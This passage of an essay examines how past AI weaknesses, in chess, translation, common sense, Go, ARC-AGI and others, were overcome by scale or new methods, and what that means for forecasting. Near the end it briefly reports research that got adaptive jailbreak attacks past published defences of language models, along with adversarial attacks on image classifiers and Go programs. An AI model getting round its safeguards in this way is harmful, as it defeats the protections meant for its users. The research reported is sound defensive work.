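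People who followed computer chess closely expected computers to beat the best human players. *ComputerChess History*, a preface from about 1990, said that beating Kasparov might take a few more years but predicted that "inevitably the humans must concede". Other experts did not expect it even a year before it happened. In 1996 the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would not challenge the best humans for many years, as he admitted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997).

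### Was Dreyfus wrong?

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Simon and Toshinori Munakata, writing alongside Seirawan, gave most of the credit to added chess knowledge rather than speed. This knowledge included a large library of openings and different ways of scoring different kinds of position. They pointed out that IBM had only doubled the machine's speed since it lost to Kasparov the year before. They estimated that each extra ply took four or five times the work, so the doubling let the machine search only about half a ply deeper.

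This may well explain the improvement in that one year. But faster hardware had added several plies of search depth over the previous two decades, and Deep Blue would have been far weaker without them. *Deep Blue and human intelligence* (McCarty, 1997) reproduces IBM's account that earlier designs meant to imitate human thinking had played badly. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the machine, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005) that searching a large enough space lets you find things without knowing how to find them. Simon was right that a computer would beat the champion, but he was wrong about the date and mostly wrong about the method.

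Dreyfus's claim about digital computers failed, since Deep Blue was a digital computer that won largely by searching through possible moves. His defenders reply that a machine that wins by examining 200 million positions a second is no evidence against his account of human skill. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) says that a grandmaster sees at once what to do, without applying rules. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, adds that chess has formal rules and, in practice, a finite number of possible games, so Deep Blue's success was unlikely to carry over to fields such as medicine or economics.

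Others doubt that people play so differently from machines. McDermott pointed out that we are unaware of almost everything our brains do, so grandmasters cannot know how much they search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* that there was no evidence yet that Kasparov's methods were very different from Deep Blue's.

A forecaster does not need to settle this argument. Even if people play chess by intuition, that does not mean a machine needs intuition to win. The sceptical argument "AI cannot do X, and Y needs X" failed at its second premise. Brey's point is more useful for forecasting because it bears on where else brute force might work.

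### Translation

Unlike a game such as chess, translation has no complete set of rules and no clear winner. In the 1960s the prospects for machine translation looked poor. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in the ten years to 1965. Dreyfus quoted Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, as calling the outlook "grim" for anyone still hoping for fully automatic, high-quality translation. In 1966 an official committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and that none was likely to do so soon. The US government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

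John Pierce, a research director at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee. Muehlhauser quotes a 1961 debate in which the AI researcher John McCarthy complained that Pierce's picture was "static" because it was based on computers as they were then. McCarthy was accusing Pierce of making the known-weakness assumption. He was right in the end, but for more than twenty years Pierce's pessimism about translation was more accurate. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer than either when he wrote in 1963 that first-rate translation would need some primitive notion of meaning, and that getting there might take time and "significant innovation".

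Around 1990, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM built a translation program that used the French and English records of the Canadian parliament instead of hand-written grammar rules. From these records, the program estimated how likely each English word was as a translation of each French word, and how likely each English sentence was to occur at all. The researchers judged just under half of its test translations acceptable. The idea came from speech recognition, where IBM had used similar statistics since the 1970s. By 1997, McDermott wrote, most speech recognizers relied on hidden Markov models, which are statistical models that engineers fit to recordings.

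Once this method existed, engineers could improve it with more text and computing power. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google reported that translations kept improving as they trained their system on more English text, up to about two trillion words. But more text was not enough to solve translation, and in 2016 Google began replacing the system with neural networks. Translation therefore needed one discovery before more text and computing power could help, and a second discovery later.

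### A test of common sense

Giving programs common sense looked even harder. Dreyfus recalled that rule-based programs of the 1970s could not follow children's stories because they lacked what a four-year-old knows. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a ten-year project to write this knowledge down in over a million statements, such as that unsupported objects fall. Brey reported that by 2001 nobody expected Cyc to solve the main problems of language understanding.

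In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test for this kind of knowledge, the *Winograd schema*, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one example, a program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big" and has to say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase. Because the two sentences are almost identical, Levesque and his colleagues thought that a program could not choose between the answers using only word statistics from a large body of text. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of similar questions right, compared with about 45% for guessing.

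Language models later beat the test, and much of the gain came from making them bigger. In 2020 OpenAI tested eight versions of its model GPT-3, trained in the same way on the same mix of text. The smallest, with 125 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), scored 66%, and the largest, with 175 billion, scored 88%. OpenAI found that 45% of the questions overlapped with the training text, but the largest model scored only about 3 percentage points lower on the rest, so memorized answers explain little of its score. Other developers had already passed 90% by giving language models extra training on questions of this type.

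In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom had helped Levesque develop the test, accepted that machines had beaten it but not that machines now had common sense. Their position resembles the reply from Dreyfus's defenders, and they may be right. But even if they are right, a forecaster who predicted in 2011 that computers would still fail Winograd schemas in 2021 would have been wrong.

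### A scaling law, with numbers

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to experiments, for how a model's errors shrink as its developers use more computation and data. A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

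N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 remains however large N and D become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so making both ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computation.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computation | Loss | Loss above the floor | Typical probability given to the right token |
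|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | 0.89 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 0.44 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 0.22 | 15% |

Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the part of the loss that scale can remove. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a developer with a fixed budget would wait about 13 years for each halving. AI companies achieved this much sooner because they also spent far more. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the data and got different constants, so the constants are uncertain, but the returns still diminish.

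Forecasters cannot use the formula to work out the loss at which a model will begin to solve Winograd schemas or write working programs, so it is still hard to predict when such abilities will appear.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), drew a general conclusion from cases like these in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in seventy years of AI research, two general methods that exploit more computation, search and learning, had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run the gains level off and the approach even holds back progress. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

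The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had supplied more of the intelligence than Sutton acknowledged. He argued that human effort had moved into designing networks and collecting data. Networks that recognize images, for example, worked well because their designers had built in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks was right about the networks of 2019, but in 2020 Google researchers left out most of that assumption and matched or beat the older designs when they trained on enough images.

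The machine-learning researcher Max Welling raised a more lasting objection. He argued that in the many fields where data is scarce, developers still need to build in knowledge of how the world works. A program can generate as many games of chess or Go as its developers need, but a hospital with forty cases of a rare disease cannot get more cases by buying more computers.

The lesson also gives forecasters no dates. Sutton claimed that general methods win in the end. Someone who believed this in 1966 would have been right about translation but could not have known whether to expect success in 1976 or 2016. Sutton also chose his examples after brute force had won, so they do not show how often it wins.

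### When brute force works

More computation is likely to remove a weakness when three conditions hold:

- There is a method that keeps improving as it gets more computation. Belle did so with each extra ply, whereas Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program had not improved in five years when Dreyfus wrote.
- There is either a goal that a computer can check or plenty of data. A chess program can tell when it has won, and a translation system can learn from millions of sentences that people have already translated.
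- Computing gets cheaper faster than the need for it grows. An extra ply cost six times as much, but human champions improved only slowly, so falling costs caught up with them. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, the same calculation gives eight years for each ply instead of five. (Whether chips, power and money will allow costs to keep falling is a separate question.)

By about 1980, a forecaster could have checked all three conditions for chess, using Thompson's results and the trend in computer speeds, and named a rough date. For translation in 1966, the first two conditions failed because nobody had a method that improved with scale and there was little digital text to learn from. For Winograd schemas in 2011, the web already held plenty of text and computing was getting cheaper, but nobody had found a method whose score rose with scale, so a forecaster could not have worked out a date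 from the price of computing.

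## Removing a weakness with a new method

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The method that beat the world chess champion in May 1997 produced only weak Go programs. That July Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go player in Princeton, told the *New York Times*, "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed "maybe ten years" when talking to *Wired*, and added that he did not like making predictions. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

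### Why chess-style search failed

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80 in chess, according to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). Go also has about 250 legal moves at each turn, so searching one move deeper takes a program about sixteen times the work even with ideal pruning, compared with six times in chess.

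Judging the positions at the end of the search was a bigger problem. A chess program can get a useful estimate of who is ahead by adding up the values of each side's pieces. In Go every stone is worth the same, and whether a group of stones survives can depend on fighting dozens of moves later. Nobody had managed to write good rules for judging Go positions, and without them searching deeper helped little, because the program could not reliably pick the better of two final positions.

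In 2006 Coulom and others found a partial answer, *Monte Carlo tree search*. The program plays the game out from a position many times, using quick, partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. It simulates more games for moves that have done well so far. Programs using this method reached strong amateur level. In March 2014 Coulom's program beat a professional with a four-stone head start, so he knew how strong the programs were when he made his guess of ten years.

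### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept this kind of search and used neural networks to guide it.

A *policy network* proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it could predict the human player's next move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best system from any other group. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself and learned to favour moves that led to wins. Without any search, the copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human games had won 11%.

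A *value network* judges positions by estimating who will win. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorized the results, because neighbouring positions in a game are almost identical and share a winner. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game the program had played against itself. The new network was nearly as accurate as repeatedly playing out the position with the strong policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

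AlphaGo's search combines the policy network and the value network. At each step it picks the move with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. If the network gives one move 40% and another 2%, then after 99 tries the likelier move's bonus is proportional to 0.40/100, or 0.004, while the untried move's is still 0.02. The search will therefore try the unlikely move soon, unless the likelier move's results are clearly better. When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

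AlphaGo played better when the network that imitated people proposed the moves than when its self-trained copy did, even though the copy was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

### What AlphaGo owed to computing power

DeepMind also built a version that ran on many machines, with 176 graphics chips instead of 8. It won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, a gain of about 210 Elo points, or slightly less than one amateur rank. The single-machine version was many ranks stronger than any earlier program, and won 77% of its games against Coulom's program even after giving it four free moves. So the new method contributed much more than the extra hardware.

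But the method needed a great deal of computation. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, 1,500 times as long as the simple rules that AlphaGo used in its quick simulated games. Training the network's first version took about three weeks on 50 graphics chips. If computers doubled in speed every two years, the machines of 1997 were about 500 times slower. At that speed, the same training would have taken nearly thirty years, so someone with a complete description of AlphaGo in 1997 could not have built it.

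Most of the ideas were also old. Researchers had developed convolutional networks, the type AlphaGo used, in the 1980s, and a backgammon program had learned by playing against itself in the early 1990s. The discovery was that these parts, at this size, could judge a Go position. The first signs of this appeared in December 2014, seven months after Coulom made his estimate, when two groups reported networks that predicted expert moves unusually well. Forecasters who read those papers had good reason to shorten Coulom's ten-year estimate.

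In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0, while playing on a single machine. (Programs of this kind still have blind spots that people can exploit.)

### A proof about perceptrons

A mathematical proof that AI systems have a weakness applies only to systems that meet the proof's assumptions. Some forecasters base their claims about a weakness on such a proof, which seems safer than relying on a record of failures.

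The *perceptron*, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, was an early neural network. It multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there are simple things it cannot do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output must be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*:

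- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output must stay off, so *t* is at least 0.
- Either input alone must switch the output on, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*.
- Both inputs together must leave it off, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

But if *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so no weights meet all the conditions.

The book's main theorems dealt with perceptrons that receive their inputs from fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in an image. Such a perceptron can tell whether the number of dark points is odd only if at least one detector is connected to all the points. It can tell whether a figure is all in one piece only if its detectors are connected to more points as the image grows. More training or faster computers don't change these requirements.

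A network with one more layer can easily compute exclusive-or. One unit switches on if either input is on, another only if both are, and the output switches on if the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers could compute such functions, but nobody had a good way to train them. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting this judgment was an important problem. Later readers often treated this guess about multi-layer networks as part of the proof.

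*Backpropagation* made it possible to train networks with several layers. Engineers replaced each unit's on/off switch with a smooth response, so that a small change to any weight made a small change to the final error. They could then work backwards through the layers to calculate the effect of every weight, and adjust all the weights a little at a time. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in 1986, seventeen years after *Perceptrons*. Seppo Linnainmaa had already described the core of the calculation in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Someone trying to predict in 1971 when the method would arrive would have had to know about the thesis and see its relevance to neural networks.

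Minsky and Papert showed in 1969 that networks with a single trainable layer cannot perform certain tasks. Their theorems still hold, but they do not limit what deeper networks can compute or learn.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a fixed number of layers, and the text goes through all of them once for each token the model writes. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a circuit of fixed depth can do anything a transformer does in one pass, provided the transformer's internal numbers have limited precision.

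Depth matters when each step of a task needs the result of the step before. Suppose someone shuffles five cups according to a written list of swaps, and the model has to give the cups' final order. Most experts believe that no fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can do this for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a given transformer cannot answer reliably in one pass once the list is long enough, however well its developers train it. It may still handle shorter lists, and a deeper transformer can handle longer ones.

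The result also does not apply once the model may write down intermediate steps. If it writes the order of the cups after each swap, it can read that order on the next pass and has to work out only one swap at a time. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as some fixed power of the problem's length, provided the number of steps the transformer may write grows in the same way. In experiments that year, Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found that shallow transformers did badly on a shuffling task when they had to answer at once, but almost perfectly when they learned to write out the steps.

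People were already using this remedy before the 2023 proof. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked examples into the prompt, a technique they called *chain of thought*. This raised the score of Google's largest model on school maths problems from 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, so the technique was of little use until large models existed.

Even so, a January 2025 *Quanta Magazine* article introduced related results as "suggesting a hard limit to their abilities", though it went on to discuss chain of thought. Readers can just as easily read too much into the encouraging theorem, which shows that suitable steps exist, but not that training will find them or that a model will carry them out correctly. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time.

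### Reasoning models

Prompting a model to show its working is limited by the text the model learned from. People mostly leave out their false starts when they write, so the model has seen few examples of someone noticing a mistake and trying again. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely available *reasoning model*, which learns to do this through reinforcement learning. During training, the model attempts the same problem many times and writes out long working each time. A program checks the final answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct ones.

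OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a method of this kind in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model received no worked examples, only rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. During training, its score on the AIME, a math contest for strong American high-school students, rose from 16% to 71%. Its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to recheck earlier steps without being shown how.

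On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's best ordinary model at the time. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%. OpenAI also reported that the score rose steadily as the model spent longer on each problem, so more computation again improved results.

Mathematics suited this method because a program can often check the answer. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement had reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set. Models have also gone beyond test problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's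 Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Reasoning training does not account for all of this progress, since developers made many other improvements in those two years.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 the researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, that a system should not be able to solve from memory. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, despite far more training. Anyone checking whether the weakness shrank with scale would have concluded, correctly, that it needed something new. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 87.5% when OpenAI allowed it about 170 times as much computation. (It had practised on the public puzzles.)

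Chollet and his colleagues have since released two harder versions, and scores on both rose quickly.

| Test | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91% (best competition entry, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.4% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | 63%, or 99.9% with a different set-up (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

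ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24%. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's grand prize with 91.25% in an offline evaluation on hidden puzzles, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Three other teams passed 85%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

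ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but in May 2026 ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

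Part of the early weakness came from the test set-up. In the standard version, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In July 2026 OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense the older parts of a long game. Its scores tripled, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The difference remains large. In December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved and 70.3% without, and the best score on the standard set-up was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster who used the May 2026 scores to judge what the models could learn would have underestimated them, because the standard set-up discarded their reasoning between moves.

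The competition entries also show how much work can follow a discovery. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard using four modest graphics chips. Several copies of a language model write small programs to solve each puzzle, test them and pass them to another copy for revision. To fit the model onto those chips, Frieder removed parts of it, stored the rest at low precision and retrained it. He credits the score to many such choices combined rather than to any single one.

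Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world made of symbols and rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this vindicating, but said nobody yet knew how robust the ability was. He expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world and better results where answers can be verified. This is reasonable, because reinforcement learning needs some way to score an attempt. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth test in early 2027, which will require new ideas rather than known ones.

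People disagree about how big a discovery reasoning models were. ARC Prize (2025) considered them "on par with the invention of LLMs". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* counts them as one of only two "kinks" in the history of AI trends, but not as an insight that overturned the existing approach. One estimate equates the change with ten times as much training computation, or about twenty months of ordinary progress, since the computation behind notable models has grown about fourfold a year. But this is an average, and the gains varied widely. Twenty more months of scaling would probably have done little to raise GPT-4o's 5% score on ARC-AGI-1, given how little the previous four years had done.

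### Can anyone forecast a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge in detail, writing in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If we could state tomorrow's discovery today, we would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history scientifically, because new knowledge strongly affects it. Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the difficulty of predicting discoveries with a Stone Age man who predicts the invention of the wheel. The man has to describe a wheel to explain his prediction, so he has already invented it.

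This argument is convincing about the content of a discovery. In 1997 nobody could have written down how AlphaGo would judge positions without doing much of DeepMind's work. But Coulom could sensibly guess, without saying how, that a program would beat the best players in about ten years. Popper allowed that some social predictions are possible. An insurance company can estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. Discoveries might similarly come at a fairly steady average rate, even if nobody can predict when each one will happen.

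Erdil makes an estimate of this type by asking how much computation people will have to use on AI before they find learning methods as good as the brain's. The lower end of his range is what they have already used, between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and the upper end is 10⁴⁵, roughly the most that evolution could have used. He treats each tenfold increase within the range as equally likely to produce such methods. In March 2025 he expected the total computation used to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three tenfold steps out of at least fifteen, or about a 20% chance. He halved this to 10% because the model might be wrong. The estimate is very rough because the range is so wide, but it doesn't require him to describe the method people will find.

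A story from physics suggests that discoveries can come at any moment. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London. By his own later account, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a street. In a chain reaction, each atom that a neutron splits releases more neutrons, which split other atoms. The AI researcher Stuart Russell uses the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to warn against betting that human ingenuity will fail.

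The story of Rutherford and Szilard is weak evidence about how fast discoveries come. Szilard had an idea in 1933 but knew of no element that would make it work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for uranium fission in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford was also right about the method he had in mind, firing particles at atoms one by one.

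People retell the story mainly because the dismissal failed so quickly. They could equally tell the story of the physicist Homi Bhabha, who wrongly predicted in 1955 that somebody would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. To learn how often expert dismissals fail, we need a sample of predictions that nobody chose for their outcomes. Wise's study comes closer to such a sample, and it found that predictions of no change were no more accurate than others.

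### A few large changes or many small ones

If discoveries in AI arrive at a steady rate, that should be easiest to see in language models, where researchers have measured progress most closely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The gain could have come from many small improvements, which would make a smooth trend likely to continue, or from a few large ones.

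In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions together, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design (which reads text one token at a time) with transformers, gives a factor of 21.7. The combined reduction was only a factor of 7.9, because the improvements overlapped. Even after adding generous estimates for things they did not test, such as better data, they could explain a reduction of less than a factor of 100.

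Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the gap between the two grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a mediocre loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending both curves to the training budgets of 2023 puts the difference at a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and amount of training text, which Hoffmann and colleagues worked out in 2022, reduced the computation needed by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction is a factor of about 3,360. Because these factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the switch to transformers and the better balance make up 88% of the total.

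This is good evidence that the benefit of a new method can depend on scale, but the exact shares are much less certain. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the factor of 352 comes from extending the curves far beyond the sizes tested. A small error in either slope would change it a lot. A factor of about 6.5 between their total and Ho's estimate is also unexplained and could come from many small improvements. The team did not experiment with training data, though they cite a September 2026 piece by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*.

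Frieder's account of many complementary choices does not contradict this, because he was describing one season's entry to a competition, when everyone already had reasoning models to build on. Gundlach and colleagues studied a decade that included a change of architecture.

Their finding weakens the case for a steady rate of discovery. Measured efficiency may have risen smoothly because companies kept increasing the size of their training runs, which made an existing discovery more useful each year. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measurement can mislead because it depends on the baseline. The efficiency of a series of ever larger transformers, all of the same modern design, appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a slightly older transformer.

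New methods may add more in large training runs than in small ones, in which case measured progress in methods would slow if computing budgets stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were preparing for large runs. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. No experiment has yet settled which explanation is right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that, if gains do depend on scale, a developer with a big computing budget could improve much more without adding hardware than one with a small budget.

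Discoveries are also hard to recognize when their benefits depend on scale. A method that greatly helps a large model may look unremarkable, or even harmful, in a small trial. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this as one reason a conceptual breakthrough might take years to produce large gains. Another is that engineers have to make a new method run well on existing chips and fit it into existing software.

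The same report calls such breakthroughs rare and says there is too little data to forecast them by extending past trends. Suppose we count three since 2012: deep networks trained on graphics chips in 2012, transformers in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If breakthroughs arrive at random, three in fifteen years is compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 24 years to one every 20 months. Starting the count in a year that had a breakthrough also makes them look more frequent than they are.

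## Weaknesses that have lasted

Chess, Go and the ARC-AGI puzzles are famous partly because machines mastered them. Weaknesses that last get much less attention, and this selection effect leads people who learn from the famous cases to expect weaknesses to disappear faster than they do. It is fairer to check every item on a list of weaknesses written before anyone knew the outcome.

### Ten weaknesses from 2018

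Marcus (2018) listed ten weaknesses of the neural networks of the day. Nine of his ten headings include the words "thus far", so he was not predicting that the weaknesses would last. But he concluded that deep learning would have to be supplemented by other techniques to reach general intelligence.

| Weakness in 2018 | December 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Reduced | Brute force. Large models can learn a new word from one definition, but training them still takes trillions of words |
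| Carries little over to new situations | Reduced | Discovery. Reasoning models can master unfamiliar games, but do less well with unfamiliar objects |
| Has no natural way to handle nested structure, such as clauses within clauses | Removed | Discovery (transformers), then brute force |
| Draws few inferences beyond what a text states | Removed for ordinary text | Brute force, then reasoning training |
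| Nobody can see how it reaches an answer | Still present | Researchers can trace parts of the process in large models, but far from all of it |
| Makes little use of existing knowledge | Reduced | Brute force. Models absorb textbooks, but developers cannot add a rule and be sure the model will follow it |
| Does not separate cause from correlation | Reduced | Brute force. Models learn causal explanations from text, but records alone often do not reveal causes |
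| Assumes a stable world | Reduced | New tools. Web search supplies recent facts, but sudden changes in politics or markets still defeat predictions |
| Gives answers that people cannot fully trust | Still present | Errors are rarer, but users often cannot tell which answers are wrong |
| Is hard to engineer with | Still present | Building a product is much easier, but nobody can guarantee how it will behave in new conditions |

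On this count, two of the ten weaknesses have gone, five have shrunk and three remain. If only full removal counts, each weakness had about a 2% chance per year of disappearing over the nine years. If the five large reductions count too, the figure is about 13%. The list probably leans towards stubborn problems, because Marcus was looking for things that deep learning could not easily fix.

The three remaining weaknesses concern whether people can rely on a system, while most of the others concern what it can do. For example, Marcus asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and wrote that as far as he knew, "nobody has even tried to tackle this sort of thing with deep learning". Chatbots now answer such questions easily, mostly because they were trained on more text.

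Marcus attributed many of the weaknesses to networks failing outside the range of their training examples. He drew this conclusion from an experiment in 1997, when he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones. The networks copied some even numbers they had never seen, but they turned 15 into 14. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so nothing in the training data required a final 1. Adding more layers did not help. Developers have since got round much of this problem by training on so much text that fewer questions fall outside the range.

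Marcus would probably call the verdict on new situations premature, given his caution about GPT-6 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*. In 2018 Marcus cited a 3D-printed turtle that a network classified as a rifle, and noted that four years of active research had produced no robust solution.

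Many defences have seemed to work until somebody designed an attack specifically against them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. They defeated six completely and one partly.

The most dependable defence is to include adversarial examples in the training data. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much scale adds to this, using a standard collection of small photographs. The best networks classify almost all of these correctly when nobody interferes. Under attack, the team's best network got 74% right, about three points above the previous record. Their curves suggest that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that even a large step towards that level would take an impractical amount of computation. More computation does shrink this weakness, then, but not at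 a practical cost. (People seem to level off near 90% too, because some of the altered pictures no longer show the original object.)

Language models have a similar weakness. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against prompts that make models break their rules. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded.

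Superhuman Go programs also have blind spots. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet amateurs could beat the new program. A team member who was a good amateur learned its approach and beat KataGo without a computer's help. The following year the group tested three kinds of defence. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. KataGo's rating accurately measured its strength against ordinary opponents, but not against opponents looking for its mistakes.

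### Driverless cars

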